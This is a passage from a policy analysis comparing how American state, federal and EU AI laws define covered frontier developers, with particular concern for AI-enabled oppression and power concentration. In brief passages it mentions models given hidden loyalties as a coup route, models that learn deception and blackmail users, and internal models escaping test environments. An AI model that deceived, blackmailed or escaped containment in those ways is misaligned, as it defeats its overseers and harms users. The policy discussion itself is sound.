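Political repression would rarely meet these conditions. Suppose a government uses a frontier model to read opposition supporters' messages and choose whom to arrest, and jails 10,000 people over two years. Imprisonment is neither a death nor, in the ordinary sense, a serious injury, and the property damage would probably be far below $1 billion. Even if 60 prisoners died, they would probably not die in a single incident. The model has not helped make a weapon, and it follows its user's instructions under police supervision.

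The definition treats human oversight as a safeguard. That makes sense for accidents, but when AI is used to oppress people, the person overseeing it is often the danger. The definition could well cover autonomous drones killing 60 demonstrators without an order, but it would probably not cover the same deaths if an officer chose the targets and approved each shot.

An earlier draft was slightly better suited to covering sustained abuse. In July 2025 the definition included harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", but the September version required a single incident. That change removed one of the few phrases that fitted oppression, which is nearly always a course of conduct. Even the July wording would not have covered ordinary surveillance, because it required a similar list of dangerous capabilities and the same kinds of harm. The legislature also broadened the definition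 by lowering the required number of deaths or injuries from 100 to 50.

The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover suppressing dissent or spreading propaganda, though the committee's staff knew about these dangers. Both analyses quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, that those who control powerful systems may use them for these purposes. Both also mention that a few large companies dominate the market for frontier models.

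This gap also limits whistleblower protection. Suppose an engineer discovers that a chief executive has given a model a secret loyalty, one of the routes to a coup described by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar. SB 53 protects the engineer who reports a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law's disclosure rules. A hidden loyalty might qualify if the model deceived its developer in a way that made a catastrophe more likely. But if the head of the company arranged the deception, the model is much less clearly evading its developer's control. Older California law protects employees who report illegal conduct, but the engineer would have to show reasonable cause to believe that some law had been broken.

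### The exclusion for the federal government

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". This changes little for ordinary surveillance, which the definition already leaves out, but it matters more for military and cyber operations. If a federal agency lawfully used a frontier model to attack a foreign computer network without human supervision, and the damage could exceed $1 billion, the developer would not have to treat that as a catastrophic risk.

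The exclusion covers only lawful federal activity, not anything done by a state police force or a foreign government. But the word "lawful" offers little protection against a government that intends to oppress people, because it may first change the law, or claim a legal power that no court reviews until years later.

The September analysis lists this exclusion among the changes meant to satisfy opponents. The Constitution is probably another reason, since American states generally cannot regulate federal operations. Congress can set rules for federal agencies, but its most detailed bill on frontier AI contains the same exclusion.

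### New York and Illinois

New York first measured a developer's size by its spending on computing. The state's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had finished SB 53. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the original act defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $5 million on computing for a single frontier model and more than $100 million in total. In the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, the act's sponsor cited the $100 million figure as proof that it applied only to the largest companies.

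A spending test can cover a well-funded laboratory that has nothing to sell, which a revenue test would not cover. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a company led by OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Such a company could build a very capable model in private and use it only for its own purposes, which is close to the exclusive access that worries people who study AI-enabled coups.

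Governor Kathy Hochul nevertheless proposed in December 2025 to replace the act with text almost identical to California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). Technology companies were then lobbying hard in the states, and President Trump was planning an executive order against state AI laws. Hochul signed the act that month, and amendments in March 2026 replaced the spending test with a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* suggests that the main practical benefit is that large developers can comply with both states' laws more easily. The drawback is that a company like Safe Superintelligence would have only the lighter duties, and only if it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations.

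The final act also omits the original's audits and whistleblower protections, CSIS reports. Its maximum fines are a tenth of the original ones: $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

New York's law still differs from California's. It gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and it requires large developers to register with the state. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). That exemption is a simple way to protect researchers directly, without using revenue as a rough way to identify them.

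New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state opened its registration website on 10 November 2026, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to enforce the law, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports. The public will not be able to read the incident reports because they are exempt from the state's public records law, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). California also keeps its reports confidential, but must publish anonymised summaries each year from 2027. Confidentiality can keep attackers from learning about a dangerous flaw, but it also makes citizens depend on officials to act on what the companies tell them.

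Illinois went further than California or New York by requiring outside evaluation of large frontier developers. Its law, SB 315, otherwise resembles SB 53, with the same revenue threshold and the same figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) confirms that all three states had enacted their laws by October 2026. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives 2027 as the starting date for the Illinois law.

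CSIS also tracked two bills that had not passed by June 2026. Massachusetts S. 2630 uses the $500 million revenue test. Michigan H.B. 4668 keeps a spending test like New York's original one and requires outside evaluation.

### The federal bills

In September, Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of Congress had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote AI. Two of the proposals for frontier developers borrow heavily from California.

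In June 2026, a bipartisan group of House members released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which uses the same $500 million revenue threshold. The draft would also make large frontier developers hire licensed outside organisations to audit their compliance, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But it could override the laws in California, New York and Illinois, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). One national rule would be cheaper for companies to follow, but enforcement would depend more on the federal government, which is one of the largest buyers of AI and one of the actors most able to oppress people.

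The more detailed bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte sponsored in July. It uses the 10^26 threshold and also measures companies partly by their AI spending. A large frontier developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous 36 months. It would have to publish a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and pay for an independent compliance audit every year. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. It would also need a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures were adequate, with a report at least every six months.

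Some of these provisions could help limit power concentration. A large, privately held developer would have to name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, so the government would know who could control its models. State attorneys general could receive incident reports and sue developers, so enforcement would not depend on federal officials alone.

The bill also has serious gaps. Its definition of catastrophic risk is nearly the same as California's, including the exclusion for lawful federal activity. A developer could postpone its public report on a model it supplied confidentially for national security reasons, as long as it sent the report to the Commerce Department. If the developer built the model only for an intelligence agency and never released it more widely, the public might never see a report. Some secrecy is reasonable for military systems, but this provision would apply it to agencies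 that can watch and coerce people.

A third federal draft would lower the compute threshold. David Sacks wrote in October 2026 that Anthropic had drafted a bill that treats models above 10^25 operations as frontier models. In the post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies but warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. His concern is fair if compute is the only test, because a tenfold lower threshold reaches many more developers. Adding a revenue or spending test would remove much of the problem.

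As of early November 2026, Congress had not enacted a frontier AI law, and supporters of state regulation were still citing the lack of a federal policy as a reason for states to do more.

### Proposals that go further

At the end of October 2026, State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a second New York bill, RAISE Act 2.0. It would cover only companies that develop frontier models and have spent more than $1 billion on them over three years. According to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), this definition is meant partly to include well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. New York would therefore regain some of the coverage it gave up when it adopted California's revenue test.

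Companies above the floor would report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and state-licensed examiners would check their safety practices. The automation reports could matter for power concentration even though the bill is about catastrophes. A company whose AI systems improve their own successors could pull far ahead of its rivals without hiring anyone, so outsiders would have few other signs of its lead.

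The bill would also let a state office limit the computing power that a developer uses for training and automated research, when necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. Unlike the duty to publish a framework, such a limit would be a real restraint on a very large company. The power to set limits would also give officials a valuable favour to grant or withhold, which was also a concern with the federal controls on Anthropic's models.

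Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar took a different approach in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would pause advanced AI development and outlaw both superintelligent systems and those with certain "precursor" traits. A ban based on a system's traits can apply to developers of any size, so its effect on small developers depends heavily on how precisely the law defines those traits. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists. If so, the act would bind many people who could not oppress anyone.

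| Law or bill | Size test for its strictest duties | Latest status |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Model above 10^26 operations that cost over $100 million to train | Vetoed in September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Model above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, original version | Over $5 million in computing for one model and over $100 million in total | Amended in March 2026 before taking effect |
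| New York RAISE Act, amended version | Same as SB 53 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same as SB 53 | Enacted, starts in 2027 |
| Great American AI Act | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Draft released in June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Model above 10^26 operations, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months | Proposed in July 2026 |
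| RAISE Act 2.0 | Over $1 billion spent on frontier models in three years | Introduced in October 2026 |

### How many models will pass 10^26 operations

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, projected how quickly that number would grow. It estimated the size of the largest training run in each future year from hardware spending, chip prices and run length. It then assumed that the sizes of other models relative to the largest would follow roughly the same distribution as in the past, and counted how many would exceed each threshold.

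Their middle projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030, assuming that somebody builds a $200 billion computing cluster by 2030. If investment levelled off, the totals for those dates would be about 10 and 61, and if it boomed, they would be about 80 and 528. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) separately forecast between 45 and 148 models above the threshold by the end of 2028.

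The observed number has grown more slowly. In May 2026, according to CSIS, Epoch AI was tracking only three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. California's stricter duties would probably cover more companies than xAI and OpenAI, the only two that CSIS concludes they would cover in practice. Epoch AI can count a model only if it can estimate the training compute, and some developers do not publish the necessary information. Anthropic had no model on the list, yet it told California's legislators that SB 53 would govern developers like itself.

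The discrepancy points to a practical weakness in these laws. If specialists cannot tell which models exceed the threshold, a state office will have to rely largely on developers to identify themselves. Revenue is easier to check, at least for companies that publish audited accounts.

Even if more models cross the threshold, the stricter duties would not necessarily apply to many more companies, because one company can train several models and the revenue test would exclude small newcomers. But more small developers would have the lighter duties. These consist mainly of publishing a short report and disclosing serious incidents, so SB 53 should remain tolerable for small developers even if Epoch AI's middle projection is right. The same growth would be much more burdensome under a law that required audits or licences based on compute alone.

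A threshold that moved with the frontier would cover far fewer models than a fixed one. Epoch AI's middle projection for 2030 includes about 11 new models within a factor of ten of the largest training run. However, developers would find it harder to predict whether a model would be covered, and a model does not become less dangerous when someone else trains a larger one.

From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the law's definitions. It can propose criteria based on what models can do, but the legislature would have to pass any change. The FRONTIER Act would let an official in the Commerce Department raise its thresholds by regulation, but not lower them, and would require a review at least every two years. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms, which can make smaller models more capable, but could not lower the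 threshold to include a model below 10^26 operations that those improvements had made dangerous.

Definitions based on capability would deal with that problem more directly. They would cover a small model that could help someone make a pathogen and exclude a large but harmless one. But a developer may not learn what a model can do until after training. Someone also has to choose the tests, and in 2026 the federal government made its tests of hacking ability secret. For oppression, it is unclear what a test should measure, because the abilities a repressive government needs most, such as transcribing calls, recognising faces and summarising messages, are also found in thousands of harmless products.

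## The proposal to regulate companies by what they spend on AI

California's revenue test does not cover a laboratory that has nothing to sell, and outsiders often cannot tell which models have passed the state's compute threshold. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose measuring a company's spending on AI instead. Ketan Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale, and Dean Ball is a policy writer who joined the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy after finishing the paper. They were concerned with AI systems that deceive people, commit crimes or help someone build a biological weapon, rather than with oppression, but a company's spending on AI is a better guide to its power than the size of any one model.

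### The $1 billion threshold

The paper's sample wording for a statute would cover any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development (R&D) in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Covered R&D means developing or training models on large and varied data, with the aim of matching or exceeding typical human ability across many kinds of task. The paper puts the number of American firms working at the frontier at five to ten.

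The spending figure is an illustration. Legislators could change it, count only spending on computing, or add a compute test. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open what duties companies would have, which could range from publishing safety information to undergoing constant inspection, as nuclear power stations do. They admit that they might disagree about the details. They are mainly defending the choice of companies as the target of regulation.

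The proposal is based on bank regulation. A regulator can approve a drug once because the pills do not change after they leave the factory. But a bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its managers stop doing their jobs, so American law supervises the bank itself. AI developers resemble banks in this respect because they are always changing their models, the software around them and their safeguards.

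The paper excludes narrow systems such as face recognition. However much an interior ministry spent on face recognition software to watch people in the capital, it would have no duties under the sample wording.

### Problems with counting training compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is a pair of models that OpenAI released in September 2024, the month in which Newsom vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering. It also made a much smaller version, o1-mini, which beat many of the best models of the time at coding and mathematics. A Microsoft paper, perhaps by accident, gave o1-mini's size as about 100 billion parameters. If OpenAI trained a model of that size on 10 trillion tokens, the usual formula gives about 6 × 10^24 operations before the extra training in reasoning, well under the threshold of 10^26.

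Such models also do better when they have longer to think, but the thresholds don't count the inference computing this takes. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might take only 10^24 in one that reasons for longer or tries many answers.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) say in *Frontier AI Auditing* that pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, still matters, but that later training and inference have become more important relative to it. The paper's 48 authors include Ball and Ramakrishnan. Caputo (2025) saw increasing evidence that the era of pretraining was ending, but that now looks too strong.

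Even the training total is hard to define. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, a statute would have to settle questions like these:

- Developers use existing models to write training data for new ones. Does the computing behind that synthetic data count?
- Training runs crash and restart from a saved point. Does the repeated work count? What about a technique that the developer tried and dropped?
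- A model might one day keep learning while people use it. Would all of its use then be training?
- A covered model might discover a more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. Does the law cover the new model because of where its design came from?

These questions can all be answered, but two states could answer them differently. Checking the total is also difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report.

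A developer can also divide a task among dozens or hundreds of small models in a multi-agent system. Each model might be below the threshold, but Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that the system is safer than one large model.

Companies fine-tune old models, combine them and connect them to new software, so it is not always clear what counts as a new model. A duty to publish safety results for each new model will therefore either apply to every minor adjustment or miss important ones. A company-level rule could instead require regular reports on any dangerous abilities the company has found in any of its models, so nobody would have to decide which models are new.

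Legislators could try to avoid proxies by naming the dangerous abilities in the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan make the good objection that if the law applies only after a developer finds a dangerous ability, the developer has a reason not to look for one.

### The case against rules on use

Howard wanted to regulate how people use AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan think this would work badly for the dangers they have in mind, because a model may learn during training to deceive, and the customer who later uses it cannot see or fix the problem. If a model tries to blackmail its user, putting the legal duty on the user makes little sense.

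The proposal's example of a burdensome use-based law is Texas HB 1709, which legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have made developers, distributors and business users write risk plans and impact assessments for any AI system that made decisions with a "material impact" on people's access to jobs, banking, insurance, education and similar services. The bill defined decisions so broadly that a firm advertising a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment because the platform's algorithm chose who saw the advertisement, and perhaps another if a chatbot had helped to write it.

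Ball and Ramakrishnan call this firm a small business, but they also say the bill exempted businesses that the federal Small Business Administration counts as small. Their example therefore fits a mid-sized firm better.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument is much weaker when applied to oppression. A model may be deceptive before anyone uses it, but a facial recognition program becomes oppressive only when somebody connects it to cameras and police. Tech Policy Press' *Bigger Might Not Be Better* also notes that algorithms that need little computing can do harm in government and education. HB 1709 may have been clumsy, but it dealt with unfair refusals of jobs and services, which are closer to oppression than the dangers Ball and Ramakrishnan list. They accept that some rules on use may be justified.

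### What a rule about the whole company can cover

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that rules about models don't cover dangerous conduct that has nothing to do with a model's properties. A developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems, or secretly abolish an internal body meant to prevent such things.

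Internal use is a more important gap for anyone worried about concentrated power. A company might keep its best model to itself and use it to make money on the financial markets. The risk would depend partly on the company's staff, its strategy and its other models. Two models can also be dangerous together when neither is dangerous alone, such as a capable autonomous agent that lacks secret biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it. A Cato Institute commentary mentions recent incidents in which models that developers were using internally escaped their test environments.

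Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar fear that a few people inside a company might keep a very capable system for themselves or give it a secret loyalty. A company-level law could make the developer report who may use its internal models, for what purposes and with whose approval. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole organisation, including its internal models and how it makes decisions about safety, because a sound test of one component can lead to a false conclusion about the company.

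Control of a company can also change hands without any change to its models. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, describes an independent trust with the power to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven founders will have 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. If either arrangement changed, different people might control some of the world's most capable AI, and no test of the models would reveal it. Investors can read about these arrangements because Anthropic is going public, but a spending-based law could require the same information from developers that stay private.

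But Ball and Ramakrishnan propose only which companies a law should cover. If legislators combined the $1 billion threshold with SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, the law still would not address a developer's role in helping a government jail its opponents.

### What counts as spending

Developers spend far more on research than the cost of their finished models suggests. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the difference for three companies, two of which disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong.

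| Company | Spending on computing for R&D | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. A spending threshold includes this work, but a threshold based on the final training run leaves most of it out.

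At present, though, the two kinds of threshold cover companies of roughly similar size. To convert operations into dollars, Denain and Wu work out how many hours of chip time a training run takes and multiply by the hourly rent. On chips that can perform 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second but run at 25% of that in practice, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 112 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, it costs about $225 million. If final runs make up between 10% and 23% of the developer's research computing, that computing costs between about $1 billion and $2.3 billion in total. Unlike the 10^26 threshold, a dollar threshold will not extend to smaller companies as computing gets cheaper.

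A $1 billion threshold would exempt the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, which charts Epoch AI's figures, puts each company's total spending at just over $300 million, compared with $9.7 billion for Anthropic. Z.ai and MiniMax publish most of their models. A spending threshold would therefore miss the kind of company that worried the California Report's experts, one with a small budget and influential models.

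Spending is easier to audit than a count of operations, but companies can still make a project look cheap. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs below $6 million. That figure excluded the cost of R1, another DeepSeek model from which V3 had partly learned. Casper and colleagues would count everything a developer spends on computing and other technical work for a project, including data, teacher models and abandoned versions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had recommended excluding abandoned versions and repeated work.

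Casper and colleagues would let a developer leave out the cost of other people's open models, which it may have no way of knowing. It could also leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, so that nobody cuts safety work to stay below a threshold. To keep a developer from publishing a half-finished model and then using it as a free resource, they suggest counting anything the same developer released within the previous six months or so.

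A company-wide total avoids some of these disputes, because no one has to decide which model a failed experiment belonged to. Other accounting questions remain. Suppose a developer pays $3 billion this year for chips that will last five years. Its accounts may spread the cost at $600 million a year, which is below the threshold. A rival that rents similar chips for $1.1 billion a year would be above it. Reported figures can also be incomplete. Z.ai's $216 million covers only computing from outside suppliers, because its prospectus does not separately report what it spent on its own research hardware.

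### Splitting a company to stay below the threshold

A company could also divide its research among subsidiaries. Imagine a parent company that spends $2.4 billion a year through three of them.

| Subsidiary | Parent's share of the votes | Annual spending on covered R&D |
|---|---|---|
| A, which trains models | 100% | $900 million |
| B, which produces data and runs experiments | 60% | $800 million |
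| C, which builds agents | 30% | $700 million |

No subsidiary reaches $1 billion, so a law that considers each one separately covers none of them. US banking law handles this with a test of common control. In general, one company controls another if it has at least 25% of any class of voting shares, can choose a majority of the directors, or otherwise has a controlling influence. By that test the parent controls all three subsidiaries, and their combined $2.4 billion is well above the threshold.

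If the parent sold most of its shares in C and kept no other influence over it, the group's total would fall to $1.7 billion, which is still above the threshold. To get below it, the parent would also have to give up control of B, which would bring the total down to $900 million. The parent would then have lost control of more than 60% of its research, so a rule about size should treat it as a smaller company.

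Ball and Ramakrishnan mention similar methods in company, bankruptcy and labour law, and expect evasion to be obvious because so few firms are at the frontier. But their sample wording has no clause about common control. SB 53 is tighter here because it counts affiliates' revenue.

Partnerships are harder to deal with than subsidiaries. Two independent laboratories could each spend $600 million and agree to share every model they build. Casper and colleagues would treat formal partners as one developer, with combined spending of $1.2 billion, but their rule might not cover an informal agreement.

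An organisation's legal form can also affect which rules apply to it. Signature Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no holding company. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* explains that most of the stricter federal rules for large banks therefore did not apply to it. An AI law would need to cover partnerships, trusts and non-profit organisations as well as ordinary companies.

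### Cheap models and other objections

Ball and Ramakrishnan are most concerned by the objection that dangerous abilities may become cheap to develop. If a model well behind the frontier could help someone make a biological weapon, a $1 billion threshold would miss many of the people who could build or misuse such a model. They concede that regulating large developers might then be inadequate, and they write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate models behind the frontier.

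Restrictions on who may possess such models would threaten personal liberty, as Howard also argued, and might not work without international cooperation. Ball and Ramakrishnan favor investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure. They think the largest developers would still need special attention because some risks will appear in their systems first.

This concession weakens the proposal less if the aim is to prevent oppression, because a cheap model does not provide police or prisons. But an actor that already has them, such as an interior ministry, can use cheap AI while spending far less than $1 billion on research.

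Some critics would rather measure what AI can do. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy institute, wants a federal standards body to define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition over time. Brundage and colleagues also define frontier AI by performance, as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. They accept that spending and revenue are easier to administer and more predictable for companies. They add that a specialised system could be dangerous in one area even if it scores poorly on general tests.

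In 2026 the US executive branch was considering another company-level approach, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. A self-regulatory organisation, similar to the one that oversees American stockbrokers, would make binding rules for every frontier developer. A federal agency would supervise the organisation, and developers could appeal to the agency and then to the courts. Critics worry that the industry would capture the organisation or that its rules would be stifling. The organisation would also get its authority from the largest AI companies and the federal government, and a rule against oppression would need to restrain both.

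### Anthropic's proposed cut-offs

Anthropic published a transparency proposal, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, on 7 July 2025, the same day as Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper. To spare small developers, Anthropic suggested a cut-off of around $100 million in annual revenue, or around $1 billion a year in R&D or capital expenditure. It described these figures as examples it had discussed internally, and asked start-ups for their views. Including capital expenditure would settle how to treat the $3 billion in chips, because the whole purchase would count in the year it was made.

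In June 2026, Anthropic proposed firmer thresholds, which would cover a developer of models above 10^25 operations if it also earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI R&D (Anthropic, 2026). The spending test could cover a company like Safe Superintelligence. The revenue test counts only revenue from AI, so it would not cover a supermarket chain that trained one large model. SB 53 would treat that chain as a large frontier developer if the model exceeded 10^26 operations.

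Anthropic has an interest in where the threshold falls. It spent $4.1 billion on research computing alone, according to Epoch AI's figures, so it would be well above the spending threshold it proposes, while smaller competitors would be exempt. The framework also proposes fines that grow with worldwide revenue, which would hurt a large company much more than SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million. It addresses the risks of biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated AI research, but it too leaves out oppression.

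### What happened when a bank threshold rose

One risk of size thresholds is that lawmakers can later raise them, as Congress did in banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of banks with at least $50 billion in assets. A 2018 law raised the threshold to $250 billion (Accountable.US, 2023). The Federal Reserve could choose which of the stricter rules to apply to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service.

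Silicon Valley Bank grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019, already more than the old threshold, to over $211 billion in 2021. The Federal Reserve's review of its later failure found that it was not subject to heightened standards while it grew. It entered the category for larger banks in November 2021, but the rules allowed a long transition, and the first enhanced standards applied only in July 2022. From then on, the bank repeatedly failed its own tests of whether it could meet withdrawals. On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

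The threshold also affected the supervisors. A new team took over in 2021, after the bank had outgrown its old category, and inherited the good rating the bank had received as a smaller firm. According to the review, this made it harder to downgrade the bank.

The threshold alone does not explain Silicon Valley Bank's failure. In its review, the Federal Reserve lists mismanagement first, and thinks stricter requirements would probably have made the bank more resilient but might not have saved it. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* criticises the review for blaming the 2018 reform when inflation and the Federal Reserve's own tightening of credit also contributed.

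Delay is also dangerous with AI, because AI companies can grow even faster than this bank did. A law that relies on last year's accounts and then allows a long transition could leave a developer unsupervised just as its models improve most. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording partly avoids this problem by covering companies that plan to spend more than $1 billion in the current year.

The comparison is weaker in two other ways. A bank's assets roughly measure how much disruption its failure could cause, but spending on an AI system is only a weak indication of the harm the system could do. Banking rules are also meant to keep large firms from collapsing, whereas a large company or state is most able to oppress people when it is doing well.

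### French firms with 49 employees

Thresholds can also influence how much firms choose to grow. Many French labour laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees, including a duty to set up a works council. In *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (2016), Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen studied French firms between 1995 and 2007. They found an unusually large number of firms just below 50 employees and a sharp drop at the threshold, which suggested that some productive firms were staying small to avoid the extra duties. They estimated that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour for firms and cost the economy about 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could have fallen freely.

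An AI company might similarly hold its spending at $990 million. A company that planned to spend $1.02 billion could do this by cutting about 3% of its research spending. OpenAI, which spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, would have had to cut at least 80% and would probably have lost its place at the frontier. France has thousands of firms with around 50 employees, but very few companies anywhere spend about $1 billion on frontier AI, so bunching would involve few companies. Those companies might well be the ones trying to catch up with the leaders, and holding them back could leave the leaders with more power.

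Discouraging growth might be one aim of a law against oppression. But a single threshold would do little to limit power, even if it changed what companies spent, because a developer that stops at $990 million is hardly less powerful than one that spends $1.01 billion.

The incentive to stay below a threshold depends on how burdensome the duties above it are. Few companies would cut their research to avoid a short annual report, but more might do so to avoid frequent audits. Legislators can reduce the incentive by adding duties in stages, as the FRONTIER Act does with its two tiers. That bill and RAISE Act 2.0 also add up spending over three years, so a developer could not escape the duties by cutting its budget for a single year.

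## The European Union's thresholds: compute, users and turnover

American lawmakers have mostly measured AI developers by training compute, revenue or spending. The European Union has three laws with size thresholds, two of which count users. The AI Act of 2024 gives extra duties to developers of the most capable models, which it identifies mainly by training compute. The Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 reserves its heaviest duties for online platforms and search engines that reach about a tenth of the EU's population. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), also of 2022, uses turnover, market value and user numbers to identify companies that control other firms' access to customers.

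| Law | Main size test | Purpose of the test | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | More than 10^25 training operations | Find models that could pose "systemic risk" | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |
| Digital Services Act | At least 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Find services that reach a large share of the public | 6% of worldwide turnover |
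| Digital Markets Act | €7.5 billion in EU turnover or €75 billion in market value, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year | Find "gatekeepers" between businesses and customers | 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeat offences |

The AI Act also bans some uses of AI whatever the size of the actor. These bans address oppression more directly than the thresholds do, but they do not cover national security.

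### The AI Act's compute presumption

The AI Act defines systemic risk more broadly than California defines catastrophic risk. Its definition includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, and sets no minimum number of deaths. But the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A government could therefore seriously harm people's rights with an older model without creating a systemic risk under the Act.

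The law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Article 51* page shows that the amendments of July 2026 left this figure unchanged. The threshold is a tenth of the usual American one, so a final training run of that size costs about a tenth as much, or roughly $22 million. There is no revenue test, so a publicly funded laboratory that trained such a model would have the same duties as Google. It would have to test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft and attack.

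A developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission, suggests that the duty should arise when a developer commits the computing resources for its main training run. The Commission would then learn about the model before it was trained.

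The developer can try to rebut the presumption when it notifies the Commission. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, it must show that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission's guidelines, as summarised in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), require evidence about the model's capabilities. A developer whose training run was inefficient might therefore show that its model performs far below the leading ones, but having few employees would not help its case.

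The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. Prighter's *Annex XIII*, a copy of the relevant part of the law, lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the kinds of input and output, and the model's results in tests of ability and autonomy.

Two other criteria concern reach. The law presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it, and the Commission must also consider the number of registered end-users. These criteria could lead the Commission to designate a cheap but very popular model. The developer of a designated model must wait six months before asking the Commission to reconsider, and must give new reasons.

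Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, people who adapt another developer's model normally take on a developer's duties only if their changes use more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that much computing power costs roughly $7 million, so a student fine-tuning the model on a rented chip would not reach the threshold.

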